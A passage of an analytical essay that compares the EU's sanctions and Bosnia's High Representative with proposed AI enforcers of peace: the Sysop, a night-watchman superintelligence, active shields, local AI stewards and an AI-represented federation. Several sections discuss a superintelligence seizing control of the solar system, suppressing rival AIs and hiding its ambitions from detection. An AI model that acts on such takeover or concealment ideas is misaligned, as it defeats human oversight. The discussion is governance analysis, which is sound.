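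Elections, rather than the Union's penalties, removed both governments, and in Hungary this happened more than seven years after the Article 7 procedure began. Voters had many other reasons to be tired of both governments, so nobody can say how much the withheld money contributed. The Union was relying on citizens' power to replace their rulers, which was one of the things its rules were supposed to protect. An enforcer of pluralism could not count on that power in a community that had never held elections.

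### Bosnia's High Representative

Bosnia has had a more powerful enforcer. The German broadcaster DW says the 1992–95 war killed around 100,000 people and displaced millions. The Dayton agreement ended the war and kept Bosnia as one country, but divided it into two largely autonomous entities. Most people in Republika Srpska are Serbs, while the Federation is home mainly to Croats and Bosniaks, who are mostly Muslim. The shared rules forbid either entity from seceding and let refugees return to the homes they fled.

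The agreement also reserved the state's three-member presidency for one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of two men, one Roma and one Jewish, who were barred from standing for it. More than fifteen years later, Bosnian politicians had still not changed the rule. Like the peace in the Holy Roman Empire, the agreement did little for people outside the groups it named.

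About 60,000 troops under NATO initially enforced the military side of the agreement. A foreign High Representative oversaw the rest but had little power at first. Forum of Federations (2025) describes the original role as a soft one that consisted of helping the parties and interpreting the agreement. The High Representative could advise politicians who had recently been at war with one another, but they could ignore the advice.

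At a conference in Bonn in December 1997, the Peace Implementation Council, a group of 55 states and organisations, welcomed the intention of Bosnia's High Representative to make binding decisions when the parties couldn't agree, and to act against officials who obstructed the peace. These became known as the Bonn powers, and they let one unelected foreigner impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. New Eastern Europe (2025) points out that the Dayton agreement doesn't mention the council.

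The first High Representative to hold the powers used them within days. The Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism* records that he imposed a law on citizenship on 16 December 1997 and made 29 decisions in 1998, ranging from state symbols to the removal of officials. Forum of Federations counts almost 1,000 decisions between 1997 and late 2025, an average of about three a month.

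Some of the office's decisions greatly improved freedom of movement. Number plates used to reveal which side a driver came from, which made it dangerous to cross the old front lines. In 1998 the office introduced a common design that removed this information. It also imposed laws that helped refugees recover homes that other people had occupied. By 2004, about a million people had returned, many to areas where another group was now the majority. Local authorities had obstructed such returns for years, so this is good evidence that an outside enforcer can protect people whom a coalition of the local communities would have abandoned.

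But the powers had no obvious limit. In June 2004, High Representative Paddy Ashdown removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in one day because Republika Srpska had failed to arrest people wanted for war crimes. The officials had no court to appeal to. BiH Dayton Project's *The Illegality of the Bonn Powers* (2022), which argues the Bosnian Serb side's case, adds that High Representatives decreed 105 amendments to the two entities' constitutions and set aside a decision of Bosnia's Constitutional Court. Objections to the powers' legal basis don't come only from that side. The legal scholar Banning (2014), in *The 'Bonn Powers' of the High Representative in Bosnia Herzegovina*, calls that basis a "legal figment".

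The enforcer here gained nearly unlimited authority without a coup or an amendment. When a difficult situation arose, the official on the spot said what he intended to do about it, and the governments behind him approved. Most of them would have said they were helping to carry out the original agreement, which was a reasonable claim in the case of the returning refugees.

### Was the High Representative partial?

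Bosnian Serb leaders have long accused the High Representative's office of taking the Bosniaks' side. The officials removed in the mass dismissals of 2004 were all Serbs, and in July 2021 the departing High Representative, Valentin Inzko, made it a crime to deny genocide. The ban applies to everyone, but it mainly affects Serb politicians who deny that the murder of about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995 was genocide. Serb representatives responded by boycotting state institutions.

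Inzko's successor, Christian Schmidt, drew the opposite complaint. Just after the polls closed in the October 2022 election, he changed how the Federation fills one of its parliamentary chambers. He said this would prevent another deadlock over forming a government. Many Bosniaks protested that it rewarded the main Croat nationalist party, and that nobody should change the rules on election night.

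Complaints from opposing sides don't prove that an official is neutral, since he could favour different groups at different times. They are also hard to assess without an agreed standard of equal treatment. If Serb leaders obstruct the shared state more often than other leaders do, a fair enforcer will punish more Serbs. The election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe supports at least part of Schmidt's record. It found that election laws he imposed in March 2024 addressed a number of its earlier recommendations, and that the legal framework was adequate for democratic elections (ODIHR, 2026).

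Schmidt also struggled to show that he held the office lawfully. The council's steering board chose him in May 2021, but the UN Security Council never endorsed the choice, so Russia and Republika Srpska refused to recognise him. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) still suggested that the Security Council might ask for a legal opinion on whether he had been properly appointed. Hobbes's argument for a sovereign depends on someone having final authority, and in Bosnia people disputed who had it.

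### The conflict with Milorad Dodik

Milorad Dodik, who led Republika Srpska for most of the period after 2006 and repeatedly threatened secession from Bosnia, tested the limits of the High Representative's powers. In June 2023 Republika Srpska's assembly passed laws to stop publishing the High Representative's decisions and to disregard the Constitutional Court's. The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, annulled the laws and made it a crime to disobey him. Dodik signed the laws anyway, and state prosecutors charged him. Schmidt had therefore issued the order and created the penalty for defying it, although Bosnian judges heard the case.

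In February 2025 Bosnia's state court sentenced Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, to a year in prison and banned him from politics for six years. Republika Srpska's assembly responded by trying to exclude the state's police and courts from its territory. State prosecutors also sought Dodik's arrest on separate charges, but he kept travelling abroad, and when state agents came for him in April, Republika Srpska's police blocked them. The foreign force in Bosnia had by then shrunk from 60,000 troops to fewer than 2,000. It was there to keep the peace and was unwilling to fight over an arrest.

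The enforcer got part of what it wanted. An appeal court upheld the verdict in August 2025, and the election commission removed Dodik as president of Republika Srpska. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, notes that he could exchange the prison sentence for a fine. In October the assembly withdrew the laws it had passed against the state's courts, and the United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik soon afterwards. DW reported that after the November election for his successor, Dodik said the people who had tried to remove him had got "two Dodiks" instead.

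The second was Siniša Karan, his party's candidate to replace him. Beta Briefing's *Ex-President Dodik's Candidate Wins Srpska Presidential Election* reports that Karan won the final count by 224,384 votes to his main rival's 213,513, after officials reran the vote at 136 polling stations because of irregularities. The enforcer could remove a leader but not change whom his voters wanted. Dodik was still serving his ban and leading his party when he declared another victory in the general election of October 2026. RFE/RL's *Nationalist Parties, Dodik Dominate Bosnian Election Amid Low Turnout* reports that nationalists also won elsewhere in the country.

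### An enforcer without a permanent head

By then Schmidt was no longer High Representative. He had announced his resignation in May 2026, and the governments on the steering board couldn't agree on a successor. The *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2026), published by the Office of the High Representative (OHR), named Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting head from 1 July and set 14 July as the target for a permanent appointment. The board missed that target, and Crishock was still in charge when its members met in Sarajevo on 1 and 2 December.

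The enforcer's outside backers disagreed over whom to appoint. According to Slobodna Bosna's *SARAJEVO U CENTRU DIPLOMATSKE BITKE* (2026), the United States and Italy backed an Italian diplomat, Antonio Zanardi Landi, while France, Germany and Britain preferred a Frenchman, René Troccaz. BiEPAG's *Has the International Community Forgotten Bosnia and Herzegovina?* (2026), an opinion piece by Giorgio Fruscione, argues that Zanardi Landi's opponents cared less about safeguarding the peace than about stopping a diplomat they considered too close to Washington. Outside backers can thus compete for control of an enforcing office, as can the communities it polices.

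Republika Srpska's officials drew a different lesson. In July, BiH Dayton Project's *Trišić Babić* (2026) quoted one of them, Ana Trišić Babić, as saying that nothing unusual had happened without a new High Representative, and that this proved Bosnia could manage without "foreign tutelage". She is partly right, because politicians who expect an outsider to impose a law have less reason to compromise on one. But the vacancy was a poor test, since Bosnia may have stayed calm because it still had an enforcer. Crishock had the same powers as Schmidt, and the OHR warned in the statement appointing him that he would act against any attempt to undermine earlier decisions.

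The foreign governments have their own test for closing the office, a list of five objectives and two conditions known as "5+2". One objective is to settle which level of government owns the former Yugoslav state's property, and Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026) reports that this was still unresolved in December 2026. One condition is that the steering board judges Bosnia to be stable. The office was supposed to be temporary, but the governments that control it decide when its work is finished, and Bosnians have no vote on the board.

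## How do the designs proposed for a world with advanced AI compare?

Bosnia's High Representative had to rely on foreign governments that disagreed and on troops who wouldn't fight over an arrest. A sufficiently powerful AI enforcer would have neither problem. Some proposals for keeping the peace with advanced technology would give one machine overwhelming power. Others would spread defence among many communities, and Ramsahoye combines a world federation with a parliament of AI representatives. Nobody has built any of these, so they can be compared only as plans.

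### One machine above everyone

Around 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who now urges a worldwide ban on superintelligence, proposed the most powerful enforcer. He called it the Sysop, after the system operators who run computer networks. He presented the idea to an audience of five, according to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who was there.

The Sysop would be a superintelligence that worked like an operating system for the whole solar system. People could do whatever they liked with the matter they owned, and might never notice the Sysop unless they tried something like building a laser and aiming it at a neighbour's house. The attempt would fail, as an illegal command does on a computer.

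Yudkowsky argued for the Sysop by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are software and live in self-governing communities called polises. He asked why no polis attacks the others. If attack is easier than defence, a single aggressor can ruin everything, and he compared waiting for one to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence had a 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor, the first 36 would more likely than not include at least one.

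If defence is easier than attack, the defences that protect a polis from conquest would also keep out rescuers, as with the castles described earlier. Its ruler could create and torture trillions of digital minds, and nobody outside could stop it. Yudkowsky called this a "hell polis".

Yudkowsky was less convincing about why anyone should trust the Sysop. He thought people fear power because evolution made humans prone to abuse it, and that an AI needn't have the same weakness. But an AI that didn't seek power could still do terrible harm if it worked from a wrong definition of a person. He also left the AI to decide whether the world needed a Sysop, once its programmers had given it sound moral foundations.

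*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 post by an AI alignment researcher, describes a narrower enforcer, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) whose name comes from Nozick's minimal state. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia invaded anyway, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. It would also prevent genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary murders to national governments.

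To stay in charge, it would block or inspect any training run that might produce a rival superintelligence. It would also keep improving itself, so that other AIs could safely become more capable too.

The researcher also wants the watchman to stop countries from claiming distant parts of space too early, prevent permanent AI-enforced dictatorships, and forbid underhanded bargaining. For example, the United States couldn't threaten to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. Each addition is understandable, but deciding which bargaining tactics are fair goes well beyond guarding borders.

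In space, a single enforcer would often be too far away to help. If one civilisation conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes putting a copy of the enforcer in every colony. The idea comes from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

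Each copy would be stronger than the colony it watched. It would stop the colony from seizing others' property, creating astronomical amounts of suffering or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It would also let no probe leave without another copy on board. The colony would govern itself in all other matters. Forethought thinks that disaster would be statistically certain without such a system. If a billion galaxies each contained a million settled star systems, and each system had a one in a trillion chance of doing something that ruined the rest, about a thousand of them would do it.

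Finnveden and colleagues suggest an AI institution that pursues a mixture of its founders' goals. It would carry out a decision people had already made about the future, whereas a night watchman would keep the peace while they decided.

The night watchman would also depend on a bargain, because the major powers would have to agree on its instructions. The researcher accepts that China might insist on an exception for Taiwan, and compares this to the compromises over slavery and representation that made the American Constitution possible. That comparison should worry small communities, because enslaved people had no say in the compromise over slavery and Taiwan might have no say in the exception.

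### Many defenders

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", automated defences that would find and destroy dangerous machines, much as white blood cells destroy germs. He was mainly worried about tiny machines that could copy themselves. A critic writing in Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the idea "seemingly suicidal", but conceded that rejecting it was much easier than finding an alternative.

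A shield strong enough to stop every attack could itself be used to impose tyranny. In *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* (2022), Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann propose that many parties each run part of the shield and watch one another as well as everybody else. If one party misused its force, the others would combine to shut its part down. The designers would assume that any part might be corrupt.

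The sensors would encrypt what they recorded and reveal it only if they found something on an agreed list. They would work like a bomb-sniffing dog, which can signal that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. William Binney, an official at the US National Security Agency, led work on ThinThread, a prototype with a similar safeguard. It would have decrypted people's data only if a judge found good reason to link them to a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections.

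ThinThread suggests that the main obstacle may be the people who would have to give up information. Even a working safeguard would be hard to check. If one part of the shield attacked somebody, the other parts could see it, but they might not notice if it secretly passed on its sensor recordings.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a less centralised approach called "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc. He would prioritise developing technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. If this worked well enough, communities would need less protection from an enforcer, but these technologies wouldn't settle border disputes or free prisoners.

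Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes giving each community its own AI steward, which Tang calls a "kami" after the spirits of particular places in Japanese religion. One might look after a river and another a city, each with a limited budget and no authority outside its own area. The stewards would cooperate on problems that crossed boundaries, but none would permanently rule the others.

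In a 2025 conversation, an AI safety advocate known as Plex told Tang that such limits wouldn't last. Tang brought up Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent ships called Minds look after their human passengers. Plex replied that if the Minds competed for power, those that used fewer resources on humans would gradually win. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans wouldn't help much, because each Mind would use as few resources as possible to meet it. Plex thinks the novels describe a good society only because the Minds share values and would unite against one that became cruel.

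Tang accepted much of this. A community that cares well for its members can still lose to one that spends everything on warships, unless somebody can punish the aggressor. Tang thought the problem would be almost trivial if defence were easier than attack. Until it is, Tang argued, groups that can defend themselves should establish the rules, and large powers should help impose them on everyone else.

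They still disagreed about how well this would work. Tang pointed out that governments agreed to phase out Freon, which damages the ozone layer, before companies had good substitutes ready to sell at scale. Plex replied that no country had ever held back a technology as valuable as AI, and that an AI developer can hide a system's ambitions more easily than others can detect them. Plex's second point is stronger, since nobody can punish a violation they don't see. But both wanted a stable system at the top that prevents the worst outcomes and otherwise leaves people free, so even the case for many local stewards included a common defence.

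Goldstein and Salib's hierarchy of democratic federations, described earlier, also spreads power among many governments, but its widest federation might be too weak to make a powerful planet obey.

### A federation with AI representatives

Ramsahoye wants a democratic world federation that protects the right to exit, lets dissatisfied groups found new communities and restrains cultures that try to take over the rest. Each culture would have an AI representative that understood its values and argued for them in a "moral parliament". The representatives would settle disputes and look for solutions that every culture could accept as reflecting its concerns.

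Ramsahoye suggests the Internet Government, an early-stage project of the Society Library, as a possible starting point. It would collect people's arguments, separate them from the people who made them, and look for laws that address every legitimate concern. It would also replace majority rule with a more demanding mathematical threshold. That might protect minorities, but someone would have to decide which concerns are legitimate, including those of a culture that regards conquest as a sacred duty.

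The federation would also need force. Ramsahoye asks for "robust mechanisms" to contain expansionist cultures but doesn't say who would command them. This would be a single-enforcer design if the federation had its own overwhelming army, or a coalition if the members kept the weapons.

### One set of tests

The table puts the designs through the same five tests. Some of the answers are inferences, because few of the proposals discuss all five.

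| Design | What it can enforce | What limits drift | What limits capture | Can people undo a failure? | What happens to the weakest community? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Nearly everything, including exit | The machine's own moral understanding | Honest builders | Only if the Sysop cooperates | It is safe while the Sysop works |
| Night watchman | Bans on invasion, mass killing and rival superintelligences | Written duties and a process for interpreting them | Joint inspection during training | Yes, if the major powers all agree | It is safe unless the founding deal leaves it out |
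| Nightwatchman on every probe | Property rights and bans on the gravest harms | Error correction and proven software | Narrow rules and varied designs | Slowly, through updates | It is safe from neighbours, but its members may not be safe from it |
| Bargained institution | Whatever the founders agree on | Goals fixed at the start | Founders who check one another | Only if the bargain allows it | It gets what it could bargain for |
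| Decentralised active shields | Bans on dangerous weapons and attacks | Public rules and mutual monitoring | The combined strength of the other parts | Yes, if most parts still work | It is safe if others come to its aid |
| Defensive accelerationism | Nothing directly, though attacks become harder | Nothing | No central office to capture | Usually, by replacing a failed defence | It is safe if it can get the defences |
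| Tang's local stewards | Local rules, plus a common defence | Narrow tasks and community control | No steward with authority over the rest | Yes, one steward at a time | It depends on larger communities |
| Goldstein and Salib's federation | Peace between regions, and more at local levels | Elections and entrenched rights | Separated powers | Yes, by voting | It has rights if it has joined |
| Ramsahoye's federation | Bans on conquest and cultural takeover, and exit | Representatives that keep to their cultures' values | A threshold above a simple majority | Unclear | It has a representative, but perhaps no soldiers |

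Most of these designs are much better at preventing invasion than at protecting members' ability to leave. Only the Sysop and Ramsahoye's federation clearly do both. Goldstein and Salib expect some planets to govern themselves with little outside input, so a member who wanted to leave one might have nobody to ask for help.

A single enforcer's rulings could change even if its software stayed the same. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that the watchman resolve ambiguities by working out what the world's powers would fairly agree to, in proportion to their power. If a small country and a large one disputed a fishing ground, and the large one doubled in strength over thirty years, the same instructions might then give it more of the fish. That would defeat much of the purpose of having an enforcer, which is to stop rights from depending on strength. The paper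 also suggests a panel of judges, which seems safer.

Forethought admits that if every colony had an identical nightwatchman, one bug could endanger them all. Varied designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one design had a flaw. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets the colonies using it go rogue. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that they all go rogue. With 100 designs whose flaws are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one group goes rogue, but almost no chance that all of them do. Variety is therefore much better if a rogue colony harms only itself, but much worse if one colony can destroy everyone. The same trade-off applies to capture, since somebody who wanted to corrupt every colony would have to corrupt all 100 designs.

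Another design would divide the power between two night watchmen. A Chinese one would oversee the United States and its allies, and an American one would oversee everyone else. But if China invaded Taiwan, the American watchman might try to stop the invasion while the Chinese watchman tried to block its American counterpart. No judge would have authority over both, which is the problem Hobbes described. The researcher recognises this problem but leaves it unresolved.

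Failures are easiest to undo where no single machine is in charge. People can replace a bad air filter or a corrupt local steward without asking the rest of the world. The major powers could amend or retire the night watchman, but only by consensus. If five powers each had an independent 70% chance of wanting to retire it, all five would agree only 17% of the time. The nightwatchmen in space could receive updates from legitimate authorities, but a message from Earth takes more than two million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy.

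A ban on war also changes how countries bargain. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* points out that war is currently the last resort when negotiations fail, so the watchman's founders would have to decide what replaces it. On Earth, the fallback could be that each country keeps what it already has, but nobody owns distant galaxies yet, so there is no obvious fallback for them.

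This matters most to weak communities, which are likely to reach new territory last. The researcher argues that the watchman should delay claims, because early claimants can't speak for future people and don't know what they are giving away. If England had traded all of Canada to the other major powers in 1700 for the whole galaxy beyond the Earth, the treaty wouldn't seem binding today. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear property rights, even if the first to arrive gets them, because later trade can move resources to whoever values them most. They note that Standard Oil's early lead didn't let it dominate the oil market forever. But trade helps people who have something to sell, and a small religious community might not have much. Delay seems better for the weakest, as long as the watchman doesn't use the delay to decide who deserves what.

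### Would Tamsin get out?

Tamsin, the digital member whose administrators refuse to release her, would do best under the Sysop. The Sysop would run beneath every computer in the solar system, so the administrators couldn't block her messages to it, edit her without its knowledge or hide a second copy of her. Yudkowsky also suggested that anyone who creates a new citizen should have to give it enough computing power to run. Under that rule, Tamsin would already have somewhere to run when she left.

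The drawback is that the Sysop could also read everyone else's mind. It also might not help Tamsin if her makers had designed her never to want to leave.

The narrower single enforcers would probably not free her, because her captivity is not an invasion or a mass killing, and one prisoner's suffering is far less than astronomical suffering. The night watchman's duty to prevent permanent dictatorship might apply to her whole community, if whoever interpreted its instructions decided that it did.

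Decentralised active shields would also struggle. Communities could agree that the sensors should report any refused request to leave, but Tamsin's administrators control the computers that the sensors would have to examine. The Foresight Institute chapter calls this the "oracle problem": an automated system can act only on the evidence it receives, and the people supplying it may be lying. Even if the other communities learned the truth, they would still have to capture the machines intact, for the sake of someone who posed no danger to them.

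In Ramsahoye's federation, the law would support a member who wanted to leave her community, but her AI representative might not. An AI that spoke for the community's values could sincerely argue that nobody should leave. The Internet Government might do better because it would represent "perspectives, not people" and could include the view of members who want to leave, though someone would first have to get the administrators to accept that view.

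If the federation did learn about Tamsin, Ramsahoye would allow only targeted, non-violent intervention. The federation could cut off the community's trade, much as the European Union withheld money from Hungary. This might work if the community needed foreign computer chips, but administrators with their own power stations and factories could hold out indefinitely. They could also pause Tamsin for as long as the sanctions lasted.

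As one remedy for manufactured AI voters, Goldstein and Salib suggest requiring random ideological variation whenever AIs reproduce. This rule might also help people like her without anyone having to rescue them, because it would make it harder for a community to create only members who never want to leave. Some would turn out to be dissenters, as the children of human communities sometimes do. Enforcing the rule would still require an inspector with access to every place where minds are made.

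### What the designs take for granted

Several of these designs depend on defence being easier than attack. Buterin aims to make defence easier, and Tang's stewards are much more secure once it is. Ramsahoye says containment would be "functionally impossible" without reliable defences against cultural attack. Decentralised active shields depend on the weaker condition that the other parts together can defeat any part that goes rogue. Goldstein and Salib don't state such an assumption, but a planet in a weak federation would be much safer if it were hard to invade.

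The single-enforcer designs don't need this assumption, because their enforcer is stronger than anyone it polices. They depend instead on people knowing how to build a superintelligence that does what its builders intended. The night-watchman proposal is explicitly for a world where researchers have basically solved that problem. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow rules.

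Some of the designs also come with more detailed plans for getting started than others. The most detailed plan is for the night watchman, which the United States and China might build under a treaty to avoid a race to superintelligence. Each country would inspect the training to make sure the other hadn't secretly made the machine loyal to its own side. The Sysop would need no treaty, because a friendly superintelligence could take control of the solar system by itself. Governments that learned of such a project before it succeeded might well attack it.

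Active shields could also provoke an attack, since rivals might strike a country before it finished a shield that made it invulnerable. The Foresight Institute chapter recommends that everyone deploy shields at the same time, but offers "no simple answer" to this danger. It also expresses a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". Defensive accelerationism has no single dangerous moment, because people can build better defences one at a time and already do.

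Other proposals include little or no account of how their arrangements would be established. Forethought would require every probe to carry a nightwatchman, but doesn't explain who would stop a country that launched a probe without one. Goldstein and Salib picture large regions of space where the ground rules are already agreed. Ramsahoye wants communities to join voluntarily and hopes that even expansionist cultures will accept a secure territory of their own as better than nothing, but a culture that expected to win a war would not have that reason to join.
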